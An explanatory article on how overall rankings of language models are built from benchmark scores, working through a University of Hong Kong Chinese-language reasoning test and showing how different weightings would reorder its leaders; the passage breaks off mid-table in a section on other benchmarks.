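# Are overall rankings of language models stable across reasoning tasks?

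## What is an overall ranking of language models, and how is it calculated?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write its own, including answers, essays, proofs and working code. Well-known families include Claude, GPT and Gemini. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The result is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. Many reasoning benchmarks have separately scored parts, or sub-tasks, such as deduction (working out what must follow from a set of facts) and commonsense reasoning.

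A leaderboard is a public table that lists models from best to worst. Some leaderboards cover a single benchmark. Others combine each model's results on several benchmarks into one number, called a composite score, and sort the models by it to produce an overall ranking.

Combining scores into one number loses information, even within a single benchmark. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 very hard questions, half about reasoning and half about knowledge. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that does its own testing of models, ran it in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 64%. Both models scored 78% on the reasoning questions. Opus led only on the knowledge questions, by 58% to 50%, so its higher total did not reflect better reasoning.

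### The weighted mean

Most composites are weighted means. If a model scores $s_i$ on component $i$, its composite score is

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

where the weight $w_i$ is the share of the composite that component $i$ contributes, and the weights add up to 1. Take three imaginary models and two tasks, each with a weight of one half:

| Model | Deduction | Commonsense | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
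| A | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| C | 80 | 80 | **80** |

Model C has the highest mean, and so ranks first overall, without leading either task. It has two good results, while A and B each have one excellent result and one poor one that lowers their mean. Similarly, in an August 2025 University of Hong Kong evaluation, one model led in basic logic, another in contextual reasoning and a third overall.

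The result also depends on the weights. Give deduction more than two thirds of the total and A overtakes C.

### Category means

Rankings based on many benchmarks are commonly calculated by grouping the benchmarks into categories, scoring each category, and averaging the category scores. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index works this way. Artificial Analysis launched version 5 on 27 October 2026, and by early December its site listed version 5.0.2, still with nine benchmarks. The weights below are for version 5.0.1 and come from the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

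| Category (25% each) | Benchmark | What models do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 66 | 10% |
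| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual recall without invention | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard reasoning and knowledge | 1,000 | 10% |

Office work, programming and factual recall make up much of this ranking, so it doesn't test only reasoning. It also doesn't simply average the benchmarks within each category. The coding score, for example, is 60% FrontierCode and 40% Terminal-Bench.

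Raschka (2026) calculates the four category scores separately. Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. The mean of these scores is 26.05, and the official total was 26.0. Raschka warns against recalculating official totals this way, because Artificial Analysis fixes the value of one input when it adds a model, but the published figure for that input can change later.

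When version 5 of the index launched, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. It led only three of the nine benchmarks, and five other models led the other six. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but only 46 points overall. A day after the launch, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the index. On Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page, Kimi was still first in late November, with Gemini 4 Carbon second.

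When an overall score weights categories equally, a benchmark counts for more if its category contains fewer benchmarks. Suppose one category has three logic benchmarks and another has a single benchmark on moral judgement. Model X scores 60 on each logic benchmark and 90 on the moral one. Model Y scores 75 on each logic benchmark and 50 on the moral one. A plain mean over the four benchmarks puts Y narrowly ahead, 68.75 to 67.5. A mean of the two category means puts X well ahead, 75 to 62.5, because the moral benchmark now makes up half of the total instead of a quarter.

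With $K$ equal categories and equal weights inside each, a benchmark in a category of $k$ benchmarks has weight $1/(Kk)$. If Artificial Analysis split its categories evenly, each coding benchmark would make up 12.5% of the index and each knowledge-work benchmark 8.3%. Its actual weights are uneven, but those are still the averages for the two categories. Weights differ much more between individual questions. Each of the 40 physics problems in CritPt has a weight of 0.25%, and each of the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience has about 0.005%, a ratio of fifty to one.

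These problems don't make category means a mistake, and a plain mean has the opposite weakness. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) describes how near-duplicate benchmarks gain influence as they multiply when every benchmark counts equally. Adding four more algebra tests, for example, moves a plain mean towards an algebra ranking. Categories limit that influence, but someone has to decide what the categories are.

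### Ranks and wins

A leaderboard can also average each model's ranks instead of its scores. In the table of three imaginary models, A comes first in deduction and third in commonsense, B does the reverse, and C comes second in both. All three have an average rank of 2, so C's five-point lead becomes a three-way tie.

Averaging a model's ranks across benchmarks counts a one-point win the same as a thirty-point win, but it doesn't require the benchmarks to share a scale. In a mean of scores, a benchmark on which models range from 5% to 95% affects the order far more than one on which they all score between 80% and 85%, even if the two have equal weight. Averaging ranks gives them equal influence.

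Some overall rankings are based on head-to-head comparisons. Judges pick the better of two models' answers to the same task, and a statistical fit turns many such choices into ratings. These are often Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Arena, a public site, ranks models from people's preferences between answers. AA-Briefcase, the largest part of the knowledge-work category in the Artificial Analysis index, uses AI judges to compare pairs of submissions on depth of analysis and on presentation. It also measures the pass rate on a checklist, which Artificial Analysis converts into artificial matches so that all three measures can go into one rating.

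On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796. To include these ratings in its overall index, a weighted mean of percentages, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2000 and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Sonnet's 1811 becomes about 0.66. After the 15% weight, its 15-point lead over Opus is worth roughly a tenth of a point in the overall index. One ranking may therefore combine wins with a weighted mean.

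### An estimated ability

All these methods have trouble when models have been tested on different benchmarks. A model that wasn't tested on the hardest benchmarks would look better in a simple mean than one that was. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about one in five of the 6,802 possible.

Their solution comes from educational testing, where examiners also have to compare students who took different papers. The technique is item response theory. It treats each model as having one hidden ability, and each benchmark as having a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of the paper's authors work, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

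$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score climbs from there. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more index points to go from an expected 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, about 13 points are enough. ARC-AGI therefore separates models close to its own level sharply, and hardly separates those far above or below it.

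The computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best account for all the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues did this with least squares, which picks the values that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each model, and the index reports the average with a 90% interval. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify for the index. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the score a model could get by random guessing counts as zero.

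The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and according to its *FAQ*, scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another. In Epoch AI's August 2026 table, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, with an interval from 158.4 to 170.3, and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with an interval from 158.2 to 169.2. Newer models have since passed both. A leaderboard without the intervals would rank GPT-5.5 Pro above Claude Fable 5, although the evidence for a difference between them is weak.

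Nobody chooses the benchmark weights in this system. A benchmark's influence on a model's estimate depends on the benchmark's slope, how noisy its scores are, and whether its difficulty is near the model's level. Because the fit is joint, adding new models can also shift the scores of old ones. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an online post in favour of a rival framework, includes this among its criticisms.

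The bigger limitation is that the index reduces capability to a single number. Every benchmark's curve rises with capability, so a model with a higher index should, on average, do better on every benchmark. Under that assumption, the pattern in the table of models A, B and C can only be noise. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot really capture what models can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. It works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation. But the errors followed a pattern. Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several fell short on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

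An index of this type assumes that rankings hold across tasks, so it is poor evidence that they do. Its prediction errors are more informative. Artificial Analysis now also publishes an index of this type, the Progress Index, alongside its weighted one.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Rank correlation puts a number on the agreement between two rankings. It runs from 1, for identical orders, to -1, for exactly reversed ones. Real rankings make a handy example. In early November 2026 the home page of Artificial Analysis ranked fifteen models in each of six fields of work. Here are four of them in two of the fields, renumbered from 1 to 4:

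| Model | Finance and accounting | Strategy and operations | Difference *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 3 | -1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 4 | -1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Spearman's rho uses the differences in rank. For $n$ models without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared differences add up to 6 and $n$ is 4, so rho is 1 - 36/60, or 0.4.

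Kendall's tau is calculated from pairs of models instead. Of the six pairs that four models make, four have the same model ahead in both fields, and the other two (Astra against Sonnet, and Sol against Sonnet) flip. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of flipped pairs, divided by the total, which gives (4 - 2)/6, or about 0.33. This makes tau easy to interpret, while a single large drop in rank lowers rho more than it lowers tau.

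Both numbers depend a lot on which models are in the list. Over all fifteen models, the same two fields give a rho of 0.90 and a tau of 0.75. The full list includes models that are clearly weaker everywhere, and these rank near the bottom in both fields, which raises the agreement. Neither measure accounts for the size of the gaps between scores. In strategy and operations, the models in second to seventh place all had scores that round to 58, and Sol, which was third in finance, was seventh.

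### Three meanings of "stable"

A ranking can be stable in the sense that the same model always comes first. By that standard the six fields were perfectly stable, with Claude Opus 5.5 on top in every one. (Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the overall index by then, was not among the fifteen.)

A ranking can also be stable in the sense that the same models make up the top group, even if their order changes. This depends on the size of the group. Opus and Astra were in the top three in all six fields, but the other model was Sol in finance and engineering, Sonnet in strategy and medicine, and Claude Fable 5.1 in law and economics. The top seven was more stable, with the same members in every field except engineering, where GPT-6.1 Terra replaced Kimi K3.1 Pro.

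In the strictest sense, a ranking is stable only if the whole order stays the same, and no two of the six fields had the same order. Rho and tau measure how close two orders are, but they can be high even when the top model changes. If the first and second of fifteen models swap places and the rest stay where they are, rho is still 0.996.

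## Which models led basic logic, contextual reasoning and the overall table in the University of Hong Kong test?

In the University of Hong Kong (HKU) test, OpenAI's o3 led basic logic with 97 points, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash led contextual reasoning with 92, and Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking), from the Chinese company ByteDance, led the overall table with 93. By contrast, the same model came first in all six fields of work that Artificial Analysis ranked in November 2026.

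The AI Evaluation Lab at HKU Business School released the results on 25 August 2025. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese-language Contexts*, compared 36 models from China and the United States and asked every question in Chinese. Fourteen were reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Twenty were general-purpose models, which answer without that phase. The lab classed the other two, GPT-5 (Auto) and xAI's Grok 4, as unified systems. GPT-5 (Auto) switches automatically between a quick mode and a reasoning mode. The lab counted the thinking and non-thinking versions of a model separately, so Doubao 1.5 Pro appears twice in the rankings.

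### Questions and grading

In this test, basic logic is the ability to apply fundamental logical rules and draw valid inferences. Its three sub-tasks are deduction, induction and abduction. Induction means drawing a general conclusion from specific observations, and abduction means finding the most plausible explanation for a set of observations.

One of the deduction questions describes a seminar with 18 participants. At least 5 young teachers are female, at least 6 female teachers are middle-aged or older, and at least 7 young women are teachers. The model has to pick the one conclusion out of four that must be true. The first and third facts both describe young female teachers, so there are at least 7 of them. Adding the 6 or more older women gives at least 13 female teachers, which is the correct option. The other three options could be false. For example, the facts don't guarantee option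 C, that there are at least 11 young teachers.

Contextual reasoning is the ability to combine knowledge, logic and strategy to solve complex problems, handle uncertainty and make value judgements. It has four sub-tasks:

- commonsense reasoning, which relies on everyday knowledge
- discipline-based reasoning, which applies knowledge of a particular subject
- decision-making under uncertainty
- moral and ethical reasoning

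A sample decision-making question describes an outbreak of a new disease. There is enough vaccine for only 30% of the population, the virus mutates unpredictably, and the vaccine's effectiveness and side effects are still unclear. The model has to propose a distribution strategy that controls the outbreak and protects vulnerable people. The question is not multiple-choice, and more than one plan could be a good answer.

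Basic logic and contextual reasoning overlap more than their names suggest. The sample question for discipline-based reasoning is a geometry problem. The line $ax + by + c = 0$ crosses a circle with centre (0, -2) and radius $\sqrt{5}$. The coefficient $b$ is halfway between $a$ and $c$, and the model has to find the shortest possible distance between the two crossing points. Since $a - 2b + c = 0$, the line always passes through (1, -2). This point is 1 unit from the circle's centre, so the shortest chord is $2\sqrt{5-1} = 4$. Solving the problem takes a chain of deductions and some school mathematics, which makes it more like the seminar puzzle than the vaccine question. The overlap also appears in the scores, as o3, the leader in basic logic, did very well on discipline-based reasoning.

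Jiang and colleagues wrote or extensively adapted 90% of the questions. Models are less likely to have seen new questions during training and to repeat remembered answers. The other 10% came from published sources, which HKU's press release for the test, *AI Reasoning and on Chinese Tasks Takes Centre Stage* (2025), lists as mainland China's high school and college entrance exams and well-known datasets. Simple questions made up 60% of the test and complex ones 40%. The lab kept that ratio within each ability, according to the Chinese version of the report, *大语言模型推理能力榜* by 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues.

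Thirty-eight master's and PhD students from leading Chinese universities graded the answers for accuracy, logical coherence and conciseness. Accuracy meant correctness or, for open questions such as the vaccine one, reasonableness. A correct but rambling answer could lose marks, so a score of 97 doesn't mean that 97% of the answers were right.

The graders followed a standard scoring procedure. But Jiang and colleagues don't report how often two graders agreed or how many questions there were, so it is hard to tell whether a lead of one or two points is more than chance. The grading probably matters most for the decision-making and moral questions, which often have no answer key.

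Language may also affect the rankings. One commonsense question asks what you call your mother's younger sister's husband's son's elder brother's mother. If the two brothers have the same mother, she is the younger sister herself. English speakers would call her "aunt", but Chinese has different words for a mother's sisters and a father's sisters. In the HKU press release, Jiang called models' reasoning "inextricably linked to their cultural and linguistic environments". Scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence about how the same models would rank in English.

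### The scores

The table below covers 11 of the 36 models, including every model that led or shared the lead in any column. The leading scores are in bold.

| Model | Basic logic | Common sense | Discipline | Decisions | Moral | Contextual | Composite | Overall place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) | 95 | 97 | 92 | 88 | **87** | 91 | **93** | 1 |
| GPT-5 (Auto) | 94 | 88 | **98** | 88 | 83 | 89 | 91.5 | 2 |
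| o3 | **97** | 90 | 95 | 73 | 80 | 85 | 91 | 3 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 96 | 97 | 81 | 86 | 74 | 85 | 90.5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92 | 94 | 93 | 78 | 82 | 87 | 89.5 | 5= |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 93 | 94 | **90** | **87** | 91 | 89.5 | 5= |
| Ernie X1-Turbo | 88 | **98** | 85 | 86 | 86 | 89 | 88.5 | 8= |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84 | **98** | 93 | 89 | **87** | **92** | 88 | 10= |
| GPT-4o | 87 | **98** | 65 | 87 | 78 | 82 | 84.5 | 16 |
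| Grok 4 | 80 | 82 | 87 | 82 | **87** | 85 | 82.5 | 19= |
| Ernie 4.5-Turbo | 74 | 96 | 76 | 87 | **87** | 87 | 80.5 | 22 |

The model that ranked first overall came first in only one task, moral reasoning, where it tied with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Baidu's Ernie 4.5-Turbo. It came third in basic logic, behind o3 and its own non-thinking version, and tied for second in contextual reasoning.

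Gemini 2.5 Flash, Ernie X1-Turbo and GPT-4o tied for first place in commonsense reasoning. GPT-5 (Auto) led discipline-based reasoning by three points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led decision-making by one. Nine of the 36 models led or shared the lead in basic logic or one of the contextual sub-tasks.

Leading one task is a weak predictor of a model's rank in the others. Grok 4 tied for first place in moral reasoning and for last place in common sense. Ernie 4.5-Turbo also tied for first in moral reasoning but came 32nd in basic logic. The basic logic leader, o3, tied for second in discipline-based reasoning with 95 points but tied for 29th in decision-making with 73. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came second to last in basic logic with 64 points but scored 83 in decision-making.

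The group of top models changes much less between rankings than the leader does. Of the ten best models in basic logic, seven were also among the eleven best in contextual reasoning (eleven because of a tie for ninth place). Those seven, together with o3 and the non-thinking Doubao 1.5 Pro, fill the first nine places overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash led contextual reasoning but placed 19th in basic logic and tied for tenth overall.

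GPT-5 (Auto) came second overall, 1.5 points behind the winner. Part of the gap may come from how it chooses its mode, since Jiang and colleagues found that it sometimes used the general-purpose mode on harder questions and got them wrong. Its score therefore depends on its choice of mode as well as its reasoning.

### How the lab combined the scores

Jiang and colleagues label the category results "weighted" scores, but their text doesn't list the weights. The published figures are enough to work them out. The winner's four contextual sub-scores give

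$$\frac{97 + 92 + 88 + 87}{4} = 91$$

which is its published contextual score. The mean of this and its basic logic score is

$$\frac{95 + 91}{2} = 93$$

which is its published composite. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the four sub-scores average 91.75, which rounds to the published 92, and the mean of 84 and 92 is 88. For o3, they average 84.5, which rounds up to 85, and the mean of 97 and 85 is 91. All 36 contextual scores and all 36 composites fit this pattern.

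The leaders' scores are so close together that many sets of weights would give nearly the same result, so a pattern that fits them could be a coincidence. Models with uneven scores are a better test. 360 Zhinao 2-o1, from the Chinese company 360, has the widest gap between the categories, with 59 in basic logic and 81 in contextual reasoning. Its composite is exactly 70, the midpoint. A split of 55% to 45% would have given 68.9 or 71.1, depending on which category counted more. Step R1-V-Mini is a useful check on the weights within contextual reasoning. It scored 96 in common sense, 80 in discipline-based reasoning, 37 in decision-making and 51 in moral reasoning. Its published contextual score is 66, which is the plain mean. If discipline-based reasoning had counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, the score would have been about 69.

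The composite is therefore

$$S = \frac{1}{2}L + \frac{1}{8}(C + D + U + M)$$

where $L$ is basic logic and the other letters are the scores for common sense, discipline-based reasoning, decision-making under uncertainty and moral reasoning. Basic logic makes up half of the total, and each contextual sub-task makes up an eighth. This is the category mean at work again. If all seven sub-tasks had equal weight, basic logic would make up three sevenths.

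Readers can't do the same calculation for basic logic, because Jiang and colleagues publish one score for it and no separate scores for deduction, induction or abduction. Different models may have led these three sub-tasks without the tables showing it.

Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) finished ahead of o3 mainly because of decision-making, a sub-task on which students judged open-ended answers. o3 scored 15 points lower there, worth almost 1.9 points of the composite under the formula. It also scored 7 points lower in common sense and 7 lower in moral reasoning, worth almost 0.9 each. It scored 2 points higher in basic logic, worth 1 point, and 3 higher in discipline-based reasoning, worth about 0.4. The net difference is 2.25 points, and the published gap is 2.

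Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked below Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) overall because it led by only about a point in contextual reasoning and trailed by 11 in basic logic, where each point adds half a point to the composite.

The composite is a mean of scores, so the sub-tasks with the widest spread affect the order most. In common sense, 31 of the 36 models scored 90 or more and the lowest scored 82, so moving from the worst score to the best adds only 2 points to a model's composite. The same move adds more than 6 points in discipline-based reasoning, where scores run from 48 to 98, and 19 in basic logic.

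Rounding also affects the order. The lab seems to have averaged category scores that it had already rounded, since the composites all end in .0 or .5. Before rounding, DeepSeek-R1's contextual mean is 86.75, which gives a composite of about 89.4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 3 (Thinking) both come out at 89.5. The published three-way tie for fifth place is therefore partly due to rounding. Even these finer figures are approximate, because the basic logic scores are also rounded.

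The lab also measured speed, cost and output length, but left them out of the composite. GPT-4o answered fastest, averaging 5.36 seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 took 127.59 seconds. Yi-Lightning cost $0.08 per thousand questions, against $6.77 for DeepSeek-R1. The non-thinking Doubao 1.5 Pro came third on cost and fourth on both speed and reasoning, and Jiang and colleagues judged it the best balance of ability and efficiency.

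### The October 2025 follow-up

The lab soon ran a harder test, and HKU (2025) announced the results on 15 October. In *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) ranked 37 models separately on each of the test's two parts, without a composite score. GPT-5 (Thinking), which wasn't in the August test, led both parts.

The first part tested multimodal reasoning, which combines text with images. Five models couldn't process images, so 32 took part. Each question required both the text and the picture. In one, models were given the minimum height for a roller coaster and had to judge whether the person in the photo was tall enough. Other tasks included everyday scenes, exam problems with diagrams, and cartoons with a social message. Twenty-nine master's and PhD students marked answers to closed questions as right or wrong and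 rated answers to open ones on a seven-point scale.

The second part used problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad and similar competitions. Three former members of the Chinese and Hong Kong olympiad training teams, one of them an international silver medallist, graded the answers. They marked correctness from 0 to 10, in half-point steps, and rated logical coherence and the originality of the method on seven-point scales. In both parts, graders practised on three answers for each new question, then marked the real ones in random order so that the order of the models wouldn't bias them.

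The table shows places, with scores in brackets.

| Model | August overall | October multimodal | October olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | not included | 1 (91) | 1 (48) |
| o3 | 3 | 3 (87) | 3 (38) |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) | 1 | 4= (85) | 17= (20) |
| GPT-5 (Auto) | 2 | 4= (85) | 14= (22) |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 4 | 8= (82) | 25 (16) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5= | 22= (75) | 2 (44) |
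| GPT-4.1 | 13 | 2 (90) | 29= (11) |

The same model came first in both parts, but the order below it changed far more than it had in August. GPT-4.1 was second with images but joint 29th in olympiad mathematics, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked almost as many places higher in olympiad mathematics than with images. The August winner stayed near the top on images but fell to the middle of the olympiad table. Of the top four in August, only o3 was in the top three for both parts.

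The two versions of GPT-5 differ by 26 points on the olympiad problems. This fits the August finding that the automatic version sometimes used its quick mode on questions that needed more work.

Olympiad scores are also composites, but the lab didn't use a plain mean. Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks for correctness, coherence and originality were 48, 39 and 36, which average 41, but its overall score was 44, so correctness must have counted for more than a third. That helped Gemini 2.5 Pro keep second place ahead of o3, which scored higher on coherence and originality but only 36 on correctness. One passage of the report describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as the olympiad leader, but the table and the report's overall analysis put GPT-5 (Thinking) first.

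### Later tests and newer models

The text reasoning test doesn't seem to have a newer edition. In August 2026 the HKU Business School AI Evaluation Lab's website listed reports on reasoning capabilities and advanced reasoning among its latest research, but no later edition of either.

In the lab's *Annual Report on Image Understanding Capabilities*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on perception, analytical reasoning, aesthetic judgement, and safety and responsibility. The leader again depended on the category. The full Chinese text, *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告* (蒋, 鲁 and colleagues, 2026), ranks Gemini 3 Pro first for the three core abilities combined, while ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 has the top score for safety. This test covers different skills from the August 2025 one, so it can't show whether the earlier ranking would hold today.

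Newer models have since superseded all those in the August 2025 table. ByteDance released Doubao Seed 2.0 in February 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance releases Doubao Seed 2.0* (2026). By late November 2026, three versions of Google's Gemini 4 held the top three places in Arena's preference ranking, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

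## Would different weights have put another model first?

Another model would have come first only if basic logic had counted for less than one twelfth (about 8%) or more than three quarters of the composite score. The University of Hong Kong lab in effect gave it half, and Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) came first. Below one twelfth, Gemini 2.5 Flash would lead, and above three quarters, o3 would. The places further down the table depend much more on the weights.

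### The weight at which two models swap places

Let $w$ be the weight on basic logic, which leaves $1-w$ for contextual reasoning. A model that scores $L$ in basic logic and $X$ in contextual reasoning has the composite score

$$S(w) = wL + (1-w)X$$

As $w$ rises from 0 to 1, each model's composite moves in a straight line from its contextual score to its basic logic score. Two models swap places where their lines cross. In the table that HKU published, Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) has 95 in basic logic and 91 in contextual reasoning, and o3 has 97 and 85. Their composites are equal when

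$$95w + 91(1-w) = 97w + 85(1-w)$$

Doubao and o3 tie when $91 + 4w = 85 + 12w$, which gives $w = 3/4$, where both score 94. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scores 84 and 92, ties with Doubao when $91 + 4w = 92 - 8w$, which gives $w = 1/12$. Doubao therefore leads for two thirds of the possible values of $w$, o3 for a quarter and Flash for a twelfth.

There is a quicker way to see how safe a place is. Suppose one model is ahead in basic logic and the other in contextual reasoning. The change in $w$ that makes them swap is

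$$\text{change in } w = \frac{\text{gap between the composites}}{\text{lead in basic logic} + \text{lead in contextual reasoning}}$$

| Pair | Gap at equal weights | Lead in basic logic | Lead in contextual | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) and o3 | 2 | 2 (o3) | 6 (Doubao) | 2/8, or 25 points |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 11 (Doubao) | 1 (Flash) | 5/12, or 42 points |
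| GPT-5 (Auto) and o3 | 0.5 | 3 (o3) | 4 (GPT-5) | 0.5/7, or 7 points |

Different weights can change the order of two models when their overall scores are close and they are good at different things. GPT-5 (Auto) and o3 are close overall, and each leads the other by several points in a different area. GPT-5 is ahead only while basic logic counts for less than 4/7 (57%) of the overall score, so second place in the Hong Kong table is much less secure than first.

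These limits change with rounding. With the unrounded contextual averages (84.5 for o3 and 91.75 for Flash), Doubao leads at weights from about 6% to 76%, and GPT-5 stays ahead of o3 up to 61%. The lab also rounded the sub-scores and the basic logic scores to whole numbers. In the worst case, Doubao's upper limit could therefore be anywhere from about 65% to 88%, and its lower limit anywhere from zero to about 15%. In both cases, equal weights are well inside the range where Doubao leads.

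### Models that no weights can put first

GPT-5 (Auto) came second at equal weights, with 94 in basic logic and 89 in contextual reasoning. No other weighting of the two scores would have put it first, because Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) scored higher in both, with 95 and 91.

One model dominates another when it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) requires the dominant model to be better on every objective, and defines the Pareto set as the models that no other model dominates in this stricter sense. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) notes that if one system dominates another, no shared set of non-negative weights can reverse their order.

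Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) dominates 32 of the other 35 models in the Hong Kong table. The exceptions are o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the non-thinking Doubao 1.5 Pro, which scores 96 and 85. o3 dominates the non-thinking Doubao, with one more point in basic logic and the same contextual score. So only Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking), o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash can come first, and each does for some value of $w$.

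A model that no other model dominates may still not rank first under any weights. In the earlier example, imaginary model A scores 90 and 60 on the two tasks, and B scores 60 and 90. If model C scored 70 on both tasks instead of 80, it would beat A on one and B on the other, so neither would dominate it. But C would average 70 under any weights, while A or B would always average at least 75. An all-round model is in this position when its scores are not quite high enough.

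Dominance also depends on how finely the scores are split. No weighting of the two categories puts GPT-5 first, but it had the best score in discipline-based reasoning, 98 against Doubao's 92. If basic logic keeps its half of the total and the other three contextual sub-tasks split the remainder equally, GPT-5 overtakes Doubao once discipline-based reasoning counts for more than about 26% of the total, roughly double its actual 12.5%. Someone choosing a model to help with school and university subjects could reasonably prefer that weighting.

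### Changing the weights of the sub-tasks

The simplest alternative to the lab's scheme is to weight the five published scores (basic logic and the four contextual sub-tasks) equally, which cuts the share of basic logic from 50% to 20%. Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) still comes first, with 91.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro is second with 90.4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rises from joint tenth to tie GPT-5 for third with 90.2. o3 falls from third to eleventh, with 87.0.

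The table shows the ranks of six models when basic logic counts for 20%, 50% or 80% of the overall score and the contextual sub-tasks share the rest equally. The calculation uses the sub-task scores, not the rounded contextual scores.

| Model | 20% basic logic | 50% (the lab's weight) | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5 (Auto) | 3= | 2 | 4 |
| o3 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
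| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 5= | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3= | 10= | 16 |

Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) moves by one place across the whole table, while o3 moves by ten and Flash by thirteen. Scores in the upper half are so close that a model with uneven results can pass many others. At 20%, less than four points separate second place from twelfth.

Giving basic logic three sevenths of the total, its share if all seven sub-tasks counted equally, changes much less and leaves the top three models in the same order.

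Doubao's lead is least secure in the open-ended sub-tasks, mainly decision-making. Dropping decision-making and sharing its weight among the other three contextual sub-tasks leaves Doubao first but cuts its lead over o3 from 2.25 points to 0.8. Dropping moral reasoning as well, so that the contextual half is just commonsense and discipline-based reasoning, leaves the two models tied at 94.75. Doubao's first place in the Hong Kong table is therefore robust to the balance between logic and context, but it depends on giving the open-ended questions some weight and on the students having graded them fairly.

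### Weight checks in other benchmarks

Several benchmark papers from 2026 check whether different weights change the ranking, and the order mostly stays the same. These benchmarks combine their components in a similar way, although none tests reasoning alone.

Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, had seven models each run a simulated online clothes shop for 30 to 45 days, in eleven scenarios. The composite score is 70% business results (growth in the shop's assets), 20% reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) and 10% continuity (not abandoning the shop). They recalculated it with weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, and then with business results alone. The same model came first each time, and the only change in the ranking was that the fifth and sixth models swapped places when reliability counted for more.

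| Model | Business | Reliability | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 |
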